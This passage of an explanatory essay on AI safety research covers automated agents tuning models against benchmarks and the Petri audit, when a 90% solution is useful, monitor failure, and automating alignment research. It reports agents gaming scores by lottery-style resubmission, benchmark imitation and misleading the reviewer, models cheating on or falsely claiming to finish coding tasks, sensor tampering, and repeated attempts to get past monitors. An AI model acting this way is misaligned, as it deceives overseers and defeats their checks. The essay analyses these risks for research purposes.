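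On Petri, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every problem and conversation length. Petri's scenarios differ from those in the benchmarks, so this result is better evidence than another set of similar questions would provide. It isn't entirely independent, though, because Anthropic helped build Petri, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both auditor and judge. Other versions of Claude had devised the methods and checked the code, so they could all have missed behaviour that Claude models tend to overlook.

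The researchers also audited weaker methods for two of the problems, to see whether a higher benchmark score meant a safer model:

| Method's place among those with a positive score | Deception, Petri rating | Prompt injection, Petri rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

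Almost all of the improvement came by the middle of the ranking. For deception, the winner was no safer than the middle method, and the method near the bottom was worse than no training, despite its positive score. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks beyond the middle of the ranking, or that such small models can't get much safer. They add that four methods per problem are too few to tell whether the gains stop. Luck in picking the winner could also account for some of the flattening.

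Another experiment gives more reason to doubt the benchmark score. The researchers ran the search again for two problems but allowed only methods that a language model rated as surprising. For sycophancy, the best surprising method closed 34% of the headroom, compared with 23% for the ordinary search at a similar point. Under Petri, however, it did worse than the ordinary method and barely better than the untrained model. For power seeking, both searches reached 41%, but the surprising method was far safer under Petri. Methods with the same score can thus behave very differently in an outside test, and a method with a higher score can do worse than one with a lower score.

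### Petri as a target

For larger models, the researchers tried to improve the Petri score itself, because running three to five benchmarks for each of ten problems would have taken too long, and a single set of conversations could cover them all. As a result, Petri could no longer serve as an outside test.

In two of these runs, 12 agents spent a week improving an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another 12 did the same for one with 72 billion. The score was the share of the ten problems that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the headroom closed on those problems. The best accepted methods scored 21.6% on the smaller model and 38.7% on the larger one.

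Some rejected methods scored much higher, up to 48% on the smaller model, but they made the model refuse more harmless requests. The winners were right at the limit for refusals. On a scale where 1 means no unjustified refusals, the smaller model's limit was 1.024 and its winner was rated 1.047, with an uncertainty range starting at exactly 1.024. The increase is tiny, but it shows that selection affects safety checks as well as scores. When agents submit hundreds of models and the best one that passes wins, the winner will probably have only just passed.

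The trial closest to real use involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, tried more than 50 sets of training data on it in about 60 hours. The best set contained around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, after its full training, reached 72%.

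The comparison favours the automated method, because the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts to raise this particular score, while the released model's 72% presumably wasn't selected that way. Chen and colleagues report no separate benchmark on which the two models could be compared, although they did reject data that made the model refuse more or show more signs of recognising a test. Anthropic calls the winning data roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the ratio compares different jobs, since the production procedure has to deal with much more than the ten problems in the audit.

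The trial shows that a small amount of data can greatly change a production-scale model's results on a broad audit. To find out whether the model became safer in general, somebody would need to test it with an audit that wasn't used in the search, preferably one with a different judge.

### Cheating, and comparisons with people

After the main runs, a monitor looked for cheating in the records of all 1,601 proposed methods and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score. One agent aptly called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer, with some overlap. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its problem. The agents often stated what they were doing in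 their reasoning, which the monitor could read, so the true rate could be higher if some agents cheated without saying so.

Picking the best of many attempts also complicates the comparison with human researchers. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't test it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the agents' result upwards, and they don't treat this as a direct comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents averaged 85% across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human idea, but that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

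All of these results depend on an existing benchmark or audit for the problem. Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too new or too rare to have one, so the agents have nothing to optimize and researchers have no way to test. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which production models usually go through.

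## When is solving 90% of the problem useful?

A claim that a technique solves 90% of a problem could mean that the technique closes 90% of the gap between a baseline and a ceiling, prevents 90% of failures, removes 90% of the expected harm, or has a 90% chance of working at all. In the January 2026 exchange, the commenter's 90% was a share of benchmark cases. Someone deciding whether to use the technique also needs to know how much harm it prevents and how likely it is to work outside the benchmark.

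These figures can differ widely. As an earlier example showed, a PGR of 0.9 can leave more than half of the original mistakes. Preventing most failures can also leave most of the harm. Suppose an AI system fails 100 times a year, and 90 of those failures cost $1,000 each while the other ten cost $100,000 each. Preventing only the 90 cheap failures would remove 8% of the harm, while preventing only the ten expensive ones would remove 92%.

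Two techniques can prevent the same number of failures on average but suit opposite uses. Suppose an AI system attempts 100 harmful actions. One monitor has a 10% chance of missing each action, independently of the others. Another monitor has a 90% chance of catching all 100 and a 10% chance of catching none.

| | Scattered misses | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of actions caught | 90% | 90% |
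| Chance that at least one action gets through | More than 99.9% | 10% |
| Chance that more than half get through | Practically zero | 10% |

The all-or-nothing monitor is much better if a single harmful action is enough to cause a disaster, but the other monitor is much better if the harm becomes serious only when most of the actions get through.

A benchmark score measures how often a technique misses cases on the benchmark, but not the chance that it stops working in real use. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of benchmark cases, and in real use has a 70% chance of catching 90% and a 30% chance of catching nothing. The expected catch rate is 63%, but the actual rate will be either 90% or zero, and the user may never find out which.

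### Tolerating a single failure

A partial solution is most useful when people can tolerate the failures it leaves. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over a long time. For example, if a program that sorts customer complaints makes 1,000 mistakes a year and each costs $20 to fix, a technique that prevents 90% of them cuts the yearly cost from $20,000 to a tolerable $2,000.

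Now suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and makes ten mistakes a year that would each cause an explosion. A technique that prevents 90% of them still leaves an average of one explosion a year. The percentage reduction is the same as before, and anybody who had to live near the plant would want the technique installed, but it wouldn't be a reason to let the AI system run the plant.

### Repeated attempts

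If each attempt to get past a monitor has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With a 1% chance per attempt, it is still 18%. To keep the overall chance below 10%, the monitor can miss no more than about 0.5% of attempts.

The usefulness of a monitor that catches 90% of attempts depends largely on what happens after an alarm. If the first alarm ends the attempts, an attacker has to get past the monitor on the first try and has only a 10% chance of doing so. A company can prevent further attempts by an employee it catches stealing, but an anonymous attacker can open another account.

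Developers can also make repeated attempts unintentionally. Suppose a training method keeps producing models with the same hidden flaw, and an audit catches the flaw 90% of the time. A developer who retrains each time a model fails the audit, without finding the cause, will eventually get a flawed model that passes.

### Adding a second safeguard

Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same actions.

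Even a modest chance of a shared blind spot can account for most of the expected miss rate. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the two monitors' misses are independent and a 20% chance that they are identical. The expected miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If all four monitors were independent, adding two more of the same kind would reduce the miss rate to 0.01%. But the developer's expected miss rate would only fall to about 2%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that all four miss the same things.

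Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks priced bundles of mortgages using data from years in which house prices had only risen, so they underestimated how many borrowers might default at once. Monitors built from the same language model, or trained on the same examples, could also fail together more often than expected.

### What to do with the alarms

Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases are bad. A monitor catches 90 of the 100 bad cases but also flags 10% of the 9,900 good ones, which makes 990 false alarms. Only about 8% of its 1,080 alarms are real. If it flagged 0.1% of the good cases, there would be about ten false alarms, and about 90% of the alarms would be real.

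The noisier monitor is still useful if reviewers can recognise bad cases, because they can find 90% of them by reading 1,080 cases instead of 10,000. But in the target situation, reviewers often can't tell which alarms are real.

People using a monitor may be able to act on its alarms even when many are false, as long as a false alarm does little harm. For example, a developer filtering training data can delete everything the monitor flags, which removes 90% of the bad examples and only 10% of the good ones. But a bank that froze the accounts of 990 honest customers to stop 90 frauds would soon have to turn the monitor off.

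### Finding out later

People can fix the causes of failures they notice. Suppose a technique lets through ten failures in the first month. If people fix enough causes each month to halve the number of failures in the next, the total will approach 20 (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on). If nobody notices the failures, there will be 120 in the first year and as many in the next.

Christiano makes a more general version of this argument. If developers keep retraining an AI system on its latest decisions, he expects its total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, to grow no faster than

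ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, k is the number of decisions made before developers can retrain the system on a given decision's results, and T is the total number of decisions. If a decision can cost at most $1 and the delay is 100 decisions, the limit on the total loss over a million decisions is $100,000, ignoring a constant factor. Over 100 million decisions the limit is $1 million, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls from ten cents to one cent. If a single decision can cause a catastrophe, the limit is not reassuring, because it is many times larger than ρ.

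The formula has been proved only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, though Christiano thinks something similar probably holds for neural networks too. A bigger problem is that the formula assumes developers can score each decision correctly. If an elicitation technique fails without anyone noticing, as Canavan and colleagues fear, developers have nothing to retrain on. Christiano also warns that low stakes don't make a situation safe. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things could get worse through thousands of small changes that nobody recognises as problems.

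### Planning for the worst case

Researchers at ARC want techniques that work even in the worst case. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes alternating between thinking of a plausible technique and thinking of a plausible story about how it could fail. He guesses there is a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody can come up with such a story. A technique that works in 90% of cases usually fails this test immediately, because anyone can point to the other 10% as a way it could fail.

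An example in ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* shows why the remaining cases could matter so much. The problem is to find out whether an AI system has secretly tampered with the sensors guarding a diamond. A second AI system looks for an experiment that would produce visible evidence of tampering. If it can do this in very few steps, something is probably wrong.

But an experiment can also produce such evidence by doing the tampering itself. Suppose this takes 200 steps in an untouched room and, as ARC assumes, exposing an AI system's tampering takes N steps when the system spent 10N + 100 steps on it. If the system spent 200 steps tampering, an experiment can expose it in ten, far fewer than the 200 needed in an untouched room, so the test works. If the system spent 2,100 steps, exposing the tampering takes 200, and the room looks no more suspicious than an untouched one. The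 test would still get a perfect score on a benchmark where every case involved 200 steps of tampering.

A system can end up in the cases a test misses even if it has no information about the test, as with the search that used Fermat's test. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, ten of which fake good results by tampering with the sensors. A monitor with a 10% chance of missing each bad plan removes nine of the ten on average. If the planner then picks a plan at random, the chance of a bad one falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But if it picks the plan with the best-looking results, and the fakes look best, it will choose a bad plan whenever at least one survives. The monitor then lowers the chance of a bad choice only from 100% to 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

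Ordinary testing may also miss rare disasters. A system that fails in 0.3% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 random tests without failing. In a million uses, it would fail about 3,000 times. According to one researcher's personal account on ARC's website, ARC hopes to use a model's internal structure to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, without having to observe one, and then train the model until the estimate is low enough.

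That is still a long way off. One of ARC's best results is a way to estimate the average output of a simple type of neural network more efficiently than by running it on random inputs, but it works for typical weights, which trained models don't have. The researcher says that work on telling whether a model's output looks good for the right reasons is mostly on hold. He can't explain how it would work and, as far as he knows, neither can anyone else at ARC.

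The post on ELK proposals claims only that the failures in ARC's counterexamples are possible, not that they are likely, and leaves it to whoever proposes a technique to rule them out. This is a reasonable way to look for a technique that people could trust without testing it in real use, but a poor way to estimate how often an existing technique will fail.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, argues that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. One commenter on the post points out that the worst case can be much easier to reason about than a realistic one. Assuming the worst for that reason doesn't give anyone a reason to expect it.

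### Making things better on average

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, used to think that solving alignment meant solving the whole problem once and for all. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he instead proposed building a "minimal viable product", an AI system that helps people do alignment research. He returned to the idea in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), writing that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

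On this view, a technique only has to work on the next system well enough for that system to help with the one after, even if it wouldn't survive every attack a superintelligence might think of. *Success without dignity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that even a basic programme of audits might make it hard for a roughly human-level AI system to fool its supervisors.

Leike also has some evidence that simple repairs can work. He reports that Anthropic dealt with one kind of misbehaviour, which it calls agentic misalignment, using some example answers and training prompts, and synthetic data for a reward model. He says the rate was essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. His main evidence for broader improvement comes from automated audits, which he describes as very imperfect but the best measure available. All these results came from models that people could still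 understand.

Leike concedes that this is alignment "on easy mode". Once models take actions that people can't follow, he expects the work to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He and ARC therefore agree that current methods might not be enough for superhuman systems. They disagree more about whether a partial solution can lead researchers to a better one before they need it.

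*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, another forum post, expresses doubt about that. It predicts that using weaker AI systems to align stronger ones will work "in many worlds but very much not all". Its main concern is ambiguous evidence, which might leave people choosing between gambling on a superhuman system and preventing its release.

An AI system that can't yet search for gaps in a monitor is much like the planner that picks at random, so improving the monitor's average performance makes the system safer. A more capable system may be like the planner that picks the best-looking result. Whether a developer can rely on average performance depends on the AI system as well as the technique, and a technique can go from adequate to nearly useless while its benchmark score stays the same.

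### Could a partial fix make things worse?

The commenter in the January 2026 exchange was afraid that developers would deploy a minimum viable fix and stop there. A fix can indeed increase the overall risk if it makes people much more willing to deploy a dangerous model. The overall risk is

chance of deployment × chance of disaster if deployed

so a technique that removes 90% of the danger still lowers the overall risk unless it makes deployment more than ten times as likely.

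Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if deployed without the fix and a 1% chance if deployed with it, and the developer will certainly deploy it once the fix is in place. If the developer had a 50% chance of deploying it without the fix, the fix reduces the risk of disaster from 5% to 1%. If that chance was only 5%, the fix raises the risk from 0.5% to 1%. So the commenter's reluctance makes more sense when the developer is cautious than when it would have deployed the model regardless.

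A fix that exploits a gap between the benchmark and reality reduces this margin. If the fix really removes only half the danger, the chance of disaster after deployment is 5%, and the developer who had a 50% chance of deploying anyway is no safer than before. The developer who had a 5% chance now faces ten times the original risk.

A fix can also remove the evidence that would have kept people worried. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and people notice 50 of the failures. A fix that prevents those 50 and 40 of the others removes 90% of the failures. Known incidents drop from 50 a year to zero, though ten failures a year still happen unnoticed.

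One reply is that nobody has to treat a partial fix as a full solution. Leike ends his optimistic post by warning that a solvable problem isn't yet solved and that people still have to do the work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes a related argument from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He has put the existential risk from misaligned AI at 7% given political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety.

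Greenblatt's view supports both sides of the argument. If effort matters that much, a fix that led people to relax could do more harm than good. But a fix could also free up effort for the remaining problems, particularly if researchers no longer had to deal with the same common failures in every new model. Which happens depends on the people in charge, so we can't find out by benchmarking the technique.

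### When AI systems do the safety research

Leike's plan depends on AI systems that do good research most of the time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that relying on such systems could lead to disaster even if they aren't trying to sabotage anything.

In the plan the paper considers, each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. This research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

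Small error rates compound over such a chain. If each assessment has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is 35%. For all ten to have a 90% chance of being right, each assessment would need to be right about 99% of the time.

Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. One example is deciding how much an honesty test or an experiment on a model organism reveals about the system people want to deploy. Another is combining many uncertain results into one conclusion.

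Their example of the second task involves ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, there is about a 10% chance that all ten are wrong, even if every experiment was done perfectly.

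Human research can have the same problem, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse for AI systems. Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a scheming test "scheming_test.py" when the model under test might see the file name. They can produce so many papers that reviewers have to hurry, and people may eventually be unable to understand some of their arguments.

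Current models sometimes misreport their work, especially when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Reviewers can catch many such errors fairly easily by running the code. The paper's argument concerns work for which nobody has an equivalent check.

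Science usually recovers from bad judgement by testing ideas repeatedly. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 led them to give up the idea. Their error harmed nobody, but if a wrong safety assessment leads to the release of a dangerous AI system, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

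### The case for going ahead

Leike thinks people can automate much of this research without first solving the fuzzy tasks. For example, researchers can measure progress on unsupervised elicitation with PGR, and progress on production models with automated audits. If AI systems have poor judgement about which ideas are promising, they can try many ideas and people can filter the results. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research.

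Partial automation already seems useful. In an informal poll at Anthropic around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

Anthropic's August 2026 study offers a more specific reply to Bowkis and colleagues. Anthropic says its agents were comparatively safe to use because it used an objective benchmark, rather than fallible human judgment, to determine whether a fix worked. This answers the objection for the score itself, but people still have to judge whether the score means a model is safer, which is one of the fuzzy tasks the objection is about. PGR has the same limitation.

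Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is optimistic about empirical alignment research because he thinks it looks much like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is more worried about research that people can't test by experiment or check with formal methods. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that even an experiment involves many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to present the results.

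Leike also suggests having models replicate the most interesting findings many times. This would catch random errors, such as a lucky run or an occasional coding mistake. A commenter on his post points out that it wouldn't catch an error that every copy of the model makes. The commenter argues that science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that research by closely related models would lose this protection. People couldn't restore it by checking a few important judgements, because the judgements are spread throughout the work.

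### Can people discount bad research?

One commenter on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues thought overconfidence was less of a concern than the paper suggests, because people who know that some AI-generated research is bad will trust all of it less, even if they can't tell which results are wrong. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human-written papers would. The main harm would be wasted effort, and decision-makers would mostly stay close to what they already believed.

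This is a good objection to the idea that reviewers would count ten papers as ten independent pieces of evidence. But to discount research by the right amount, people need to know how often it is wrong, and they will underestimate this if they can't recognise every error. If they find ten errors in 100 results but miss another ten, the true error rate is 20%, not 10%. The commenter's optimism also depends on what decision-makers believed beforehand. Someone who already thinks the next system is safe will deploy it whether the evidence is good or bad.

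Someone who tests robots and other physical systems gave a different reply. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter and measure how many their tests cover, which is easier to supervise than a single judgement about safety. They also have methods for finding situations missing from the list, though the commenter accepts that no list is complete. This would help with the coverage of experiments, but not with correlated evidence or with deciding whether a test is relevant to alignment.

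### Which results can be mostly right?

Whether a partial solution is useful depends on the part of the research. An AI system that proposes 100 training methods can be wrong about 90 of them if experiments can identify the good ones and failed experiments do no damage. AI-written code for an experiment needs to be more reliable because a mistake could change the result unnoticed, but a second team can independently rewrite the important parts to catch such mistakes.

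Searching for flaws is useful mainly when it finds some. If an AI system reports 20 possible flaws in a model and people can confirm two, they have learned something valuable despite the 18 false alarms. They learn much less if it reports none, as with any audit that finds nothing.

A safety assessment used to decide whether to deploy a powerful system meets almost none of the conditions that make a 90% solution useful. One failure may be intolerable, the errors are likely to be correlated, and people may discover them too late. Mostly correct research isn't enough in this case, and the extra papers that automation makes possible may add little protection.

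Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to measure how well AI agents do on such work. One is to give an agent the records of a finished research project too recent to be in its training data, and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. Another is to test whether a method of supervision helps non-experts judge tasks that otherwise only experts can judge. They also propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them.

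All three are stress-test benchmarks, so they could have their own gaps from reality. Using finished projects leaves out the ones nobody managed to finish, and errors that people ask an agent to hide may be easier to find than errors nobody knows about.
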